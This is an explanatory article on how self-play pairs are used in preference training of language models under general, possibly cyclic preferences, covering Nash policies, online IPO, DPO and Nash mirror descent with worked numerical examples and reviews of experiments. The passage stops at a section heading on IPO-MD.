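# How self-play pairs are built when language models learn from general human preferences

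## Comparing responses when preferences can run in a circle

Preference training is one of the last stages in building a language model. A developer draws two responses to a prompt, finds out which one a judge prefers, and adjusts the model to produce responses like the preferred one more often. ChatGPT and Claude both went through a version of this process, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In self-play, the two responses come from the current model, or from that model and an opponent derived from it, much as a chess program improves by playing copies of itself. The researchers who brought self-play to preference training want a model that no rival beats on average, even when preferences run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

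A *policy*, written π, is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the fixed starting model, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and preference training must keep the policy close to it. The *preference function* P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that response y beats response y′ for a given prompt. P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1, and a response compared with itself wins half the time. The *judge*, which decides each comparison, can be a person, a trained preference model, or a language model instructed to compare responses. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret P(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y, so it describes a population. P(y ≻ π) is the average probability that y beats a response from policy π,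 and P(π ≻ π′) is the average probability that a response from π beats one from π′.

Ordinary RLHF adds an assumption, the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each response a single score r(y) and sets

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The developer fits the scores to a set of comparisons, much as chess ratings are fitted to game results, and then trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses. Because the scores are ordered, the scoring model can't represent preferences that run in a circle. It also fixes the size of every preference. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds multiply (4 × 4 = 16), so the model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, even if people's actual preference is different.

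### A circle from people who each have a clear order

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s over whether single individuals hold circular preferences. A population can hold them even if no individual does. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, the first person ranks them Z, X, Y; the second, Y, Z, X; and the third, X, Y, Z. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A person picked at random therefore holds each of these preferences with probability 2/3.

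This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that some assignment of scores can reproduce the majority's verdict on every pair if and only if those verdicts contain no such cycle. When a developer pools labels from many annotators, the majority's verdicts can contain a cycle even if no individual annotator's preferences do.

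Circles can also appear among policies. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about dice. Let responses be the numbers 1 to 9, with the higher number always winning. One policy picks evenly among 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The policies form a circle even though the responses are perfectly ordered, so three models that beat one another in a ring do not prove that the judge's preferences over responses are cyclic.

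### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The table gives each response's chance of winning against each opponent, and the last column uses an even mix of all three as the opponent.

| Response | against A | against B | against C | against an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
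| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 56.7% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 46.7% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 46.7% |

Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data. With even sampling, A therefore gets the top score, and B and C tie about 0.41 below it. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but A actually loses to C 60% of the time. A policy trained to maximize the score ends up always answering A, and a rival that always answers C beats it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) connects this behaviour to the Borda rule, a classical voting method that elects the option with the best average standing.

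A response's average win rate depends on which other responses it is compared with. If the list contains three identical copies of C, so that an even draw yields C three times in five, the average win rates become 50% for A, 56% for B and 48% for C. B now has the highest average, though no one's preferences have changed. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) raises this as an objection to the Borda rule in general. The problem is worse for language models, because they produce the same answer in many near-identical wordings and their mix of answers changes after each round of training.

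The score can also go wrong when preferences don't form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which two-fifths of a population rank three options K, L, M and three-fifths rank them M, K, L. A majority prefers M to each alternative, but reward-based training put almost all its probability on K, which nobody ranks last. A method based on head-to-head wins converged to M.

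Back to A, B and C. Any policy that always gives the same response has a rival that beats it, so a policy that nothing beats has to mix. The right proportions follow from making every response win exactly half the time against the mixture. A gains 30 points over an even chance when it meets B and loses 10 when it meets C, so holding A to one half takes three times as much C as B. B gains 20 points against C and loses 30 against A, so holding B to one half takes one and a half times as much C as A. That leaves A with 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2. To verify:

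- A wins 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5
- B wins 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5
- C wins 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5

If each response wins exactly half of its comparisons against a policy, every blend of those responses does too, so no rival can do better. Such a policy is the *Nash policy* of the game in which two players each submit a policy and the payoff is the win rate. Duplicate responses don't weaken the policy, because three identical versions of C would share C's half of the probability.

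Dudík and colleagues were studying systems such as search engines, which learn from users' choices between two rankings, and wanted a definition of "best" that does not assume one response beats all others. They defined the *von Neumann winner* as a randomised choice that wins at least half the time against every alternative. One always exists because the game is symmetric, so its value is one half, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed strategy that secures that value. Voting theorists had already found the same object, which they call a *maximal lottery*. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) credits Germain Kreweras with introducing it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn with independently discovering it and studying it more fully in 1984, and notes that it is unique except in negligible special cases. Munos and colleagues later applied it to language models as Nash learning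 from human feedback.

Liu and colleagues showed that the Nash policy always gives the response that beats all the others, if there is one. Otherwise, barring ties, it mixes at least three responses. Munos and colleagues argue for mixing because it is more stable. In another of their three-way examples, with three groups of people of nearly equal size, a tiny change in the groups' shares switches the reward-trained policy from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash policy's proportions shift only slightly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that a mixed target is more honest about disagreement, since it records a conflict that a single answer would hide.

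One drawback is that one user in six gets B, which loses to A four times in five. Another is that the payoff is an average, so being unbeaten is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that a response that some people love and others hate can have the same expected win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable.

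### The game with a leash

Some researchers train toward the pure Nash policy just described. Many others add a penalty for leaving the reference model, partly because judges are unreliable on unfamiliar text. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, stress that a learned preference model is accurate only near the responses in its training data. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models coincide and grows as they part. The payoff to a player with policy π₁ against an opponent with policy π₂ becomes

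J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

The *KL strength* τ sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference policy. Each player's penalty is subtracted from its own score and added to the other's, so J(π₁, π₂) and J(π₂, π₁) still sum to 1.

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for any positive τ, and Ye and colleagues proved that both players use the same policy in it. The equilibrium is unique because there is only one best reply to any fixed opponent. A player's payoff is its win rate, which is linear in its policy, minus a strictly convex penalty. Equilibrium strategies in a constant-sum game are interchangeable, so if two different Nash policies existed, each would be a best reply to both itself and the other. There would then be two best replies to the same opponent, which the penalty rules out. Below, "Nash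 policy" means the equilibrium policy of this game, including the penalty, unless stated otherwise.

The best reply also has a formula. Against a fixed opponent μ, the policy that maximises the payoff is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ): start from the reference model and tilt it toward responses that beat the opponent. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, which gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

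In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived this condition as the stationary point of online IPO, a self-play training loss. Because the policy appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point condition that an algorithm has to solve iteratively. Horwitz and colleagues write the same condition in logits (log-probabilities up to a constant), so that the Nash policy's logits equal the reference model's logits plus each response's win rate divided by τ. They describe this as the common target of the Nash-learning algorithms. Economists call it a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better replies without playing only the best one.

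Taking two responses and subtracting removes the unknown constant of proportionality:

log[π(y)/π(y′)] − log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] = [P(y ≻ π) − P(y′ ≻ π)]/τ.

The left side is how far training has shifted the odds between y and y′. The right side is the difference in their win rates against the current policy, divided by τ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at τ = 0.1 the Nash policy can raise one response's odds over another's by a factor of at most e^10, about 22,000. Any particular paragraph has such a small probability that it can remain very unlikely even after an increase of this size.

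For the running example, with a reference model that gives A, B and C one third each, solving the condition numerically yields these policies:

| KL strength τ | A | B | C | Highest raw win rate any rival can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 32.0% | 32.4% | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | 43.7% | 19.6% | 36.6% | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 35.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 50.3% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

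With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to the reference model, and a rival that always answers A beats it by a wide margin. The policy is still the Nash policy, because the rival's extra divergence penalty outweighs its gain in win rate. The guarantee that no rival beats the Nash policy therefore holds exactly for the payoff J but only approximately for the win rate alone, and the approximation improves as τ shrinks. As τ shrinks, A's share also rises before it falls, because A is the best reply to a nearly even mix and C becomes a good reply only once A is common.

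To say how far a policy is from the target, researchers use the *duality gap*, here in the form that Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, give it:

gap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂).

The first term is the best rival's score against π, and the second is π's score against the rival it does worst against. By symmetry these are the same rival, so the gap is twice the amount by which that rival's score exceeds one half. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses half this quantity and calls it suboptimality, which matters when comparing results. The gap is zero exactly when π is the Nash policy. Without the penalty, always answering A has a gap of 0.2, because C beats it 60% of the time. The even mix has a gap of 0.133, and the 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 mixture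 has a gap of zero. Nobody can search through every rival to a real language model, so experiments report results against a handful of opponents, and good results show only that the model does well against those opponents.

### Computing an answer and finding out the question

So far we have treated P as a known table. In practice, whether P is known depends on who labels the pairs, and that changes what the pairs are used for.

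If the judge is a fixed preference model, the game is fully specified before training starts, and the developer can look up the entry for any two responses. The game has far too many responses to solve directly, so the developer computes its equilibrium by drawing pairs and labelling them. These labels add no new information about people. Munos and colleagues used a fixed judge in their experiments on summaries of online posts. They trained it on 92,820 human comparisons, and it agreed with human raters on about 78% of held-out ones. Self-play against such a judge can at best find the judge's Nash policy. In the running example, people prefer C to A 60% of the time. If the judge's estimate were 45% instead, A would beat every other response in the judge's game, and without the penalty even a flawless algorithm would converge to always answering A.

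If people label the pairs, each comparison both updates the policy and gives a little information about the game. The update proposed by Munos and colleagues can use a person's yes or no in place of the judge's probability, but telling a true 60% from an even 50% with a margin of two standard errors takes about 100 such labels on a single pair of responses. Ye and colleagues write that earlier Nash-learning work studied how to compute the best policy for a known preference function, while they study how to find it when the preferences must also be learned. Two years later, Nan and colleagues criticized most of the literature for the same focus on known preferences, adding that each update affects which responses are sampled next and therefore which parts of the game can be observed at all. Self-play against a preference model can also be combined with collecting new comparisons. Ye and colleagues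 trained a preference model, ran self-play against it, gathered new comparisons, and retrained the model on everything collected so far, for three rounds.

A *self-play pair* consists of two responses from the current policy, or one from it and one from an opponent derived from it. Comparing y with a draw from π estimates P(y ≻ π), the quantity on which the fixed-point condition depends. But these pairs show only what the policy already tends to produce. If the policy gives A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, about one pair in fifty compares A with C, so collecting 100 such comparisons takes some 5,000 pairs, most of them A against A. An *exploit–explore pair* takes one response from the current best policy and the other from a policy chosen because comparisons with it are still uncertain, which Ye and colleagues call the enhancer. With human labels, using an enhancer could produce a comparison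 of C with A long before the current policy would. With a fixed judge model, there is less reason to use one, because the developer can look up any comparison and only has to discover which rare responses would do well if the policy produced them.

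## Drawing both responses from the current model

The simplest self-play pair consists of two independent responses from the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues introduced *online IPO*, which trains on such pairs. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), an earlier method that learns from a fixed collection of labelled pairs.

### Offline IPO improves on a fixed opponent

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced the original IPO, now often called offline IPO. Their opponent μ never changes. It is whatever distribution produced the responses in the dataset, and the aim is to find the policy that maximises

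P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is the best reply to μ. The shift in log-odds between two responses is h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]. When π is the best reply, h(y, y′) equals [P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ for every pair.

A developer could fit this equation by least squares, except that the right-hand side contains win rates against the whole of μ, while the dataset has only a single yes or no about y and y′. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the single label is enough. If both responses come independently from μ, putting the label (1 if y won, 0 if it lost) in place of the difference in win rates changes the expected squared error only by a constant. This works because h is one term for y minus the same term for y′, and the label, averaged over all the partners y might meet, is y's win rate. Each pair then enters the loss twice, as a win with target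 1/τ and in reverse order as a loss with target 0. The two squares combine into

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²,

where y_w is the response the judge preferred and y_l is the other one.

The target is 1/(2τ) however strongly the winner is preferred. The strength of the preference affects the average target through how often the labels conflict. If y beats y′ with probability p, the loss pulls h toward +1/(2τ) in a fraction p of cases and toward −1/(2τ) in the rest, so the average target is (p − ½)/τ.

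In the running example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. At τ = 0.1, the average targets are 3 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for C over A. No policy can meet all three, because log-odds around a circle must sum to zero and these sum to 6. With evenly drawn pairs, least squares subtracts 2 from each target, which leaves B and C level and A one unit above them. With an even reference model, the policy then gives A 57.6% of the time and B and C 21.2% each. The fit removes the circular part of the preferences and keeps only each response's average win rate against the data.

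As τ shrinks, this policy concentrates on A. At τ = 0.01 it answers A 99.99% of the time, which leaves it as exposed to C as a policy trained to maximise a score. So offline IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but still depends on which responses are in the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which one response beats every other and IPO still gives a different response more probability. In its construction with three evenly sampled responses, the first beats each of the others 58% of the time, and the second beats the third 92% of the time. The second response has the higher average win rate across all three, 61% against 56%, so IPO favours it.

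Chen and colleagues also proved that for any preferences with an overall winner, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank that winner first. A distribution that samples the winner nearly all the time is enough, because the winner then wins about half its comparisons and every other response wins a smaller share. Nobody knows the winner in advance, but a policy that improves during training will sample it more and more often.

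A fixed dataset also leaves out some responses that the model could give. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, only two of which appear in the dataset. The loss then determines only the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, so a policy can minimize the loss while giving nearly all its probability to the third.

### Letting the data follow the policy

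One step of online IPO works like this:

1. Draw two responses to a prompt, y and y′, independently from the current policy.
2. Get a label from the judge. If the judge is a preference model that returns a probability p, weight the two possible outcomes by p and 1 − p, which amounts to fitting h(y, y′) to (p − ½)/τ.
3. Take a gradient step that reduces the squared error, treating the two responses as fixed data.
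4. Draw fresh pairs from the updated policy and repeat.

The third step includes a *stop-gradient*, which makes the optimiser ignore how changing the policy would also change which responses it draws. The lowest loss any policy can reach on a pair is p(1 − p)/τ², which is smaller for lopsided pairs than for evenly matched ones. Without the stop-gradient, the policy could therefore reduce its loss by pairing good responses with bad ones.

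The same stop-gradient explains where training can stop. For any fixed μ that covers all responses, the gradient of the IPO loss is zero only at the best reply to μ. In online IPO, μ is the current policy, so the gradient is zero only if the policy is the best reply to itself, which is true only of the Nash policy. Calandriello and colleagues call the Nash policy the minimiser of the online loss, but "stationary point" is more exact, since the loss function changes whenever the policy does.

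Suppose training in the running example has reached a mix of 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. Against this mix, A wins 54% of the time, C 52% and B 36%, so the target places A a little above C. If A's share then grows to 80%, with 10% each for B and C, A is mostly compared with itself. A now wins 52% of the time and C 56%, so the target places C above A. This reversal happens without anyone having to detect the cycle. A fixed dataset drawn from the first mix would have kept favouring A.

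A's share doesn't start to fall right away, though. Ignoring the penalty, it grows as long as A wins more than half its comparisons. A's win rate is ½ + 0.3π(B) − 0.1π(C), which drops below one half only when C is more than three times as common as B. B wins just 28% of the time against the second mix, so B's share shrinks first, and A's starts to fall after that.

At the unpenalised Nash policy (A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2), the pushes cancel, so the policy stops moving even though the judge's preferences are still cyclic. One pair in nine compares A with B, and A's win rate in these is 30 points above 50%. One pair in six compares B with C, where B's win rate is 20 points above 50%, and one in three compares C with A, where C's is 10 points above. Frequency times the margin above 50% is 1/30 in each case, so every response gains from one rival what it loses to the other.

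The size of each policy update affects whether the loop converges. Chen and colleagues studied a cruder loop in which the developer collects pairs from the current policy, solves the whole IPO problem on them, and repeats. Each round therefore moves the policy all the way to the best reply to the previous policy. In the running example at τ = 0.01, starting from an even mix, the policy goes to almost pure A, then almost pure C, then B, then A again. Chen and colleagues considered a symmetric three-way cycle in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a. They proved that the loop, with a fixed reference model and only the latest policy's data, keeps oscillating on this cycle if τ is below a/√3. They also proved that the loop converges for any preferences if τ is large enough, and in the running example any τ above about 0.19 is enough. They then ran the loop on 118 cyclic preference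 tables they had built from quality ratings of real model responses, and the oscillations grew on average as τ shrank.

Online IPO takes one small step before drawing new pairs, so its opponent is never a whole round out of date. This makes jumps of this kind less likely but does not guarantee convergence. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the method converges when τ is large enough.

### Why this is self-play

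The obvious way to get better at a game is to freeze a copy of yourself as the opponent, take a small step that improves your payoff against it, and then update the copy. For the preference game, this *self-play gradient ascent* moves the policy along the average, over responses y drawn from π, of

∇log π(y) · [P(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Here ∇log π(y) is the change in the model's parameters that most quickly makes y more likely. The bracket is y's win rate against the policy, minus the penalty for how much more likely y is under the policy than under the reference model.

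Calandriello and colleagues proved that online IPO's expected update points in the same direction. The gradient of its loss is the average over pairs of

2 · [h(y, y′) − (p − ½)/τ] · [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)].

Swapping the names of y and y′ flips the sign of both brackets and leaves their product unchanged. The two responses therefore contribute equally, so one can keep only the ∇log π(y) part and double it. Averaging over y′ turns p into P(y ≻ π) and h into log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] minus a constant. The constants then vanish because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over responses drawn from π. This leaves the self-play expression times a negative number proportional to 1/τ, so gradient descent on the loss is gradient ascent in the self-play game. The argument requires both responses to come from the policy being trained, so offline IPO, which uses a fixed dataset, has no such link to self-play.

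In their code, Calandriello and colleagues multiplied the loss by τ and dropped the terms that don't depend on the policy. This gives a form that is easier to read,

−log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] + τ h(y_w, y_l)²,

which raises the winner relative to the loser and charges for the square of the total shift.

Their equivalence concerns averages over many pairs. Tiapkin and colleagues later showed that the gradient from each individual sample also has a familiar form. For one pair with a yes-or-no label, online IPO moves the policy along

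[∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)] · [label − ½ − τ h(y, y′)].

REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, makes each sampled response more likely in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. In the *leave-one-out* version, the baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. With two responses, the baseline for each is the other's reward. With a reward of ½ for the winner and 0 for the loser, each reduced by that response's τ log(π/π_ref), leave-one-out REINFORCE gives exactly the expression above. Tiapkin and colleagues' version also clips very large values of the second bracket.

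Online IPO is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with two samples per prompt, where the reward comes from comparing the two samples. Methods like IPO are attractive offline because they avoid reinforcement learning, but they differ little from it once the policy generates its own data.

For a single pair at τ = 0.1, the formula gives a push of ½ to a winner whose odds against the loser have not yet changed. The penalty shrinks this push to zero when h reaches 5, meaning training has multiplied the odds by about 148. Past that point, the update lowers the winner's odds.

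Pushing one response up and the other down also reduces noise. An update that adjusts only y and one that adjusts only y′ are equally noisy estimates of the same direction. Online IPO averages them, and the average can't be noisier than either one. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which the two estimates are not positively correlated, and averaging then at least halves the variance.

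A self-play pair does two jobs, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) separates them. In its generalised loss, one distribution ρ supplies the two responses whose odds the step adjusts, and another distribution μ supplies the opponent that determines their win rates. If θ stands for the policy's logits and Pμ for the list of every response's win rate against μ, the gradient is

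2Σ(ρ) · (θ − θ_ref − Pμ/τ).

The bracket measures how far the policy is from the best reply to μ. Horwitz and colleagues describe the matrix Σ(ρ) as a preconditioner, meaning it rescales the step without moving the point where the bracket is zero. The opponent therefore determines the policy that training moves toward, while the source of the pairs determines how fast each response's probability changes along the way. When both responses come from π, each response's logit moves at a rate proportional to its current probability, so self-play is slow to raise the probability of good responses that the policy rarely produces.

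### The same pairs with a different loss

Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), an older loss that also uses h and τ. It minimises −log σ(τ h(y_w, y_l)), which treats τh as the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores. A developer can run DPO online by drawing both responses from the current policy, as in online IPO. The two methods then differ only in the target each pair sets for h. For a pair considered alone, in which y wins with probability p, the average target is (p − ½)/τ under IPO and log[p/(1 − p)]/τ under DPO.

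| y beats y′ | IPO target × τ | DPO target × τ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 4.60 |
| 100% | 0.50 | infinite |

In an appendix, Calandriello and colleagues worked out when the Nash policy is also a stationary point of online DPO. Every response would have to satisfy

P(y ≻ π) = average over y′ from π of σ(P(y ≻ π) − P(y′ ≻ π)).

They proved that this never holds with two responses unless both are equally likely to win. If y wins 80% of the time, τ = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the Nash policy produces y 57% of the time, while online DPO settles at 80%. The condition holds for a symmetric rock–paper–scissors cycle with an even reference model, but only because every response wins exactly half the time. Calandriello and colleagues showed that when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual RLHF solution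 is a stationary point of online DPO.

For close contests, however, the practical difference is smaller than these results suggest. Near zero, σ(x) is approximately ½ + x/4. Substituting this into DPO's stationarity condition gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(4P(y ≻ π)/τ), which is the Nash condition with a quarter of the KL strength. In the running example, even with its preference cycle, online DPO at τ = 0.4 has a stationary point within half a percentage point of the Nash policy for τ = 0.1. So online DPO can also reach a mixed policy when preferences are cyclic, though its KL penalty is weaker than τ implies.

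The approximation fails when some responses win or lose by a lot. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider two responses, one of which always wins. DPO drives the loser's probability to zero however large τ is, whereas offline IPO with even data and τ = 1 leaves it at 38%. They add that in a small dataset even an 80% preference can look unanimous, because the judge may have seen the pair only once or twice. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the penalty, whereas a win rate can't. Drawing new pairs throughout training reduces the small-sample problem but doesn't help when preferences really are one-sided.

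Tiapkin and colleagues compared the online DPO and online IPO losses on a synthetic game whose preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Online DPO diverged, while online IPO's distance from the Nash policy rose and fell during training instead of shrinking steadily.

### The summarisation experiment

In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues tested online IPO on a small language model with 770 million parameters. The model had already been trained on example summaries. It then wrote pairs of summaries of news articles, and a preference model with 3 billion parameters estimated the probability that one was better than the other. For the final evaluation, Google's PaLM 2 compared summaries from the different training methods.

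The comparison covered six methods, all trained on freshly generated responses: online IPO, online DPO, SLiC, Nash-MD-PG, IPO-MD, and a reinforcement learning baseline (RL) with a Bradley–Terry reward model. SLiC resembles DPO but stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it is large enough. Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD draw responses from a blend of the current policy and the reference model. Each table entry is the percentage of comparisons that the row's method won against the column's method.

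| | IPO-MD | SLiC | DPO | Nash-MD-PG | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 79.1 |
| IPO-MD | – | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 77.8 |
| SLiC | | – | 50.7 | 52.1 | 72.8 |
| DPO | | | – | 52.0 | 72.7 |
| Nash-MD-PG | | | | – | 72.9 |

Each figure is the average of nine comparisons (three training runs of one method against three of the other), each on 2,000 articles. The standard deviations range from 0.4 to 4.1 points, so online IPO and IPO-MD perform about equally well and both are clearly better than the rest. The online versions of IPO and DPO did much better than their offline versions, though Calandriello and colleagues caution that the setup strongly favoured online training because the starting model could already write good summaries.

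They conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods, but the table is weak evidence for that. It contains no cycle, and a single score per method would reproduce it to within about three points, so the experiment didn't test whether a method can handle cyclic preferences.

The margin over the RL baseline is probably too generous, because the researchers selected the other five methods for their ability to beat it. They chose the baseline by its performance against the starting model after 10,000 training steps. For each of the other methods, they searched checkpoints up to 30,000 steps and several settings of τ, and kept whichever did best against the baseline. Using different articles for the final comparison didn't remove this advantage.

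It is also unclear whether the trained model was close to the Nash policy. Online IPO worked best at τ = 1. At that penalty strength, the exact Nash policy can't change the starting model's odds between any two summaries by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. A policy that close to the starting model could beat it at most 62% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% win rate over a baseline chosen for beating the starting model. Either training stopped well short of the fixed point, or the code scaled the penalty differently from the formula. DPO worked best at τ = 5, which fits the rough factor of four between the two losses, although the researchers tried only a few widely spaced values.

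Calandriello and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model on one task. Online IPO's advantage over DPO did not appear in a later experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues, who trained Gemma-3-4B, a model about five times larger, on general instructions and had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model judge the results. Online DPO beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 1.7 points.

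## Drawing the opponent from a mixture with the reference model

In online IPO, the opponent changes whenever the policy does, and the policy can circle the Nash policy instead of converging to it. In *Nash mirror descent*, or Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues steady the opponent by moving it part of the way back toward the reference model. Mirror descent is a family of optimisation methods in which each step maximises a gain minus a penalty for moving away from a starting point. In Nash-MD, the penalty is a KL divergence.

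### One update, step by step

The opponent is a *geometric mixture* m of the current policy and the reference model:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) · π_ref(y)^β.

The *mixing weight* β sets how far the opponent moves toward the reference model. At β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, as in online IPO, and at β = 1 it is the reference model. A geometric mixture averages the two models' log-probabilities, so a response is common in it only if both models give it reasonable probability.

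With step size η, one update of Nash-MD works like this:

1. Form the mixture m with β = ητ.
2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ m).
3. Set the new policy proportional to m(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ m)).

The last step finds the policy that maximises η P(π ≻ m) − KL(π ‖ m). This step already includes the pull toward the reference model because it starts from the mixture m rather than the current policy.

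Munos and colleagues shrink the step size η during training, setting it to 2/(τ(t + 2)) at update t, counting from zero. The mixing weight is therefore 2/(t + 2), which starts at 1, falls to 2/3 and then 1/2, and tends to zero.

In the running example at τ = 0.1, the first opponent is the same even reference model. The first update gives A 57.6% and B and C 21.2% each, which is the offline IPO solution for evenly drawn data. The second opponent gives A 41% and the others 29% each. Against this opponent, A wins 55.9% of comparisons, C 48.2% and B 43.6%, so the next update raises C's probability relative to B's. After five updates, the policy gives A 51.3%, B 16.4% and C 32.3%. Further updates move it toward the Nash policy, which gives them 43.7%, 19.6% and 36.6%.

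### Why Nash-MD needs no past models

In many classical methods for solving games, the mixture of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy may keep cycling. To use such a method, a developer would have to store every past version of a language model and draw responses from all of them. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference model, which the developer keeps anyway to compute the KL penalty.

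Munos and colleagues proved that the latest policy itself converges, a property called *last-iterate convergence*. If π* is the Nash policy, each update satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_new) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_old) + 2η².

With the shrinking step size above, the distance after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The proof depends on using the same mixture as both the opponent and the starting point of the step. The win-rate and penalty terms then add up to ½ − J(π*, m), which is never positive because no opponent beats the Nash policy in the penalised game. This leaves only the shrinking factor and an error of 2η².

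Ordinary online mirror descent starts its step from the same mixture but measures win rates against the current policy, so the terms do not combine in this way. Munos and colleagues note that MTPO, which uses this update, also converges. However, its speed depends on the smallest non-zero probability that the reference model gives any response, which is tiny for text and does not appear in the Nash-MD bound.

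The theorem assumes a table with one adjustable probability per response, exact win rates and an exact solution of every step, so it doesn't cover neural networks or noisy labels. The bound is also loose. At τ = 0.1, it guarantees a distance of 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates, while the running example reaches about 0.012 after five updates.

Later methods have stronger guarantees, in which the distance shrinks by a constant factor per update. Tiapkin and colleagues get such a guarantee by adding a second penalty for moving away from the previous policy, though each outer update requires solving a smaller game. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence for another form of mirror descent, at a rate that depends on the structure of the preferences.

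Stronger regularisation, through a larger τ, also speeds up convergence, but to an equilibrium further from that of the unpenalised game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) illustrates this trade-off and addresses it by solving a series of penalised games, using each solution as the reference model for the next. It names Nash-MD as one method that could solve each game.

### Nash-MD-PG: the version for neural networks

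Nobody can list the win rate of every possible paragraph, so Munos and colleagues also introduced *Nash-MD-PG*, where PG stands for policy gradient. It draws y from the current policy and y′ from the mixture, gets a label, and moves the policy along

∇log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Only y's probability changes directly, since y′ serves as the opponent and nothing more.

Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step where Nash-MD solves an optimisation problem. It also penalises distance from the reference model instead of the mixture. The change of penalty makes no difference for a single step, because the gradient of KL(π ‖ m) with the mixture held fixed is β times the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref).

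The most important change is to β. In Nash-MD it equals ητ and decreases to zero, but in Nash-MD-PG the developer chooses a value and usually keeps it constant. The convergence theorem does not apply to that choice. Munos and colleagues suggest decreasing β during training to bring practice closer to the theory, but leave this to future work.

### IPO-MD: both responses from the mixture

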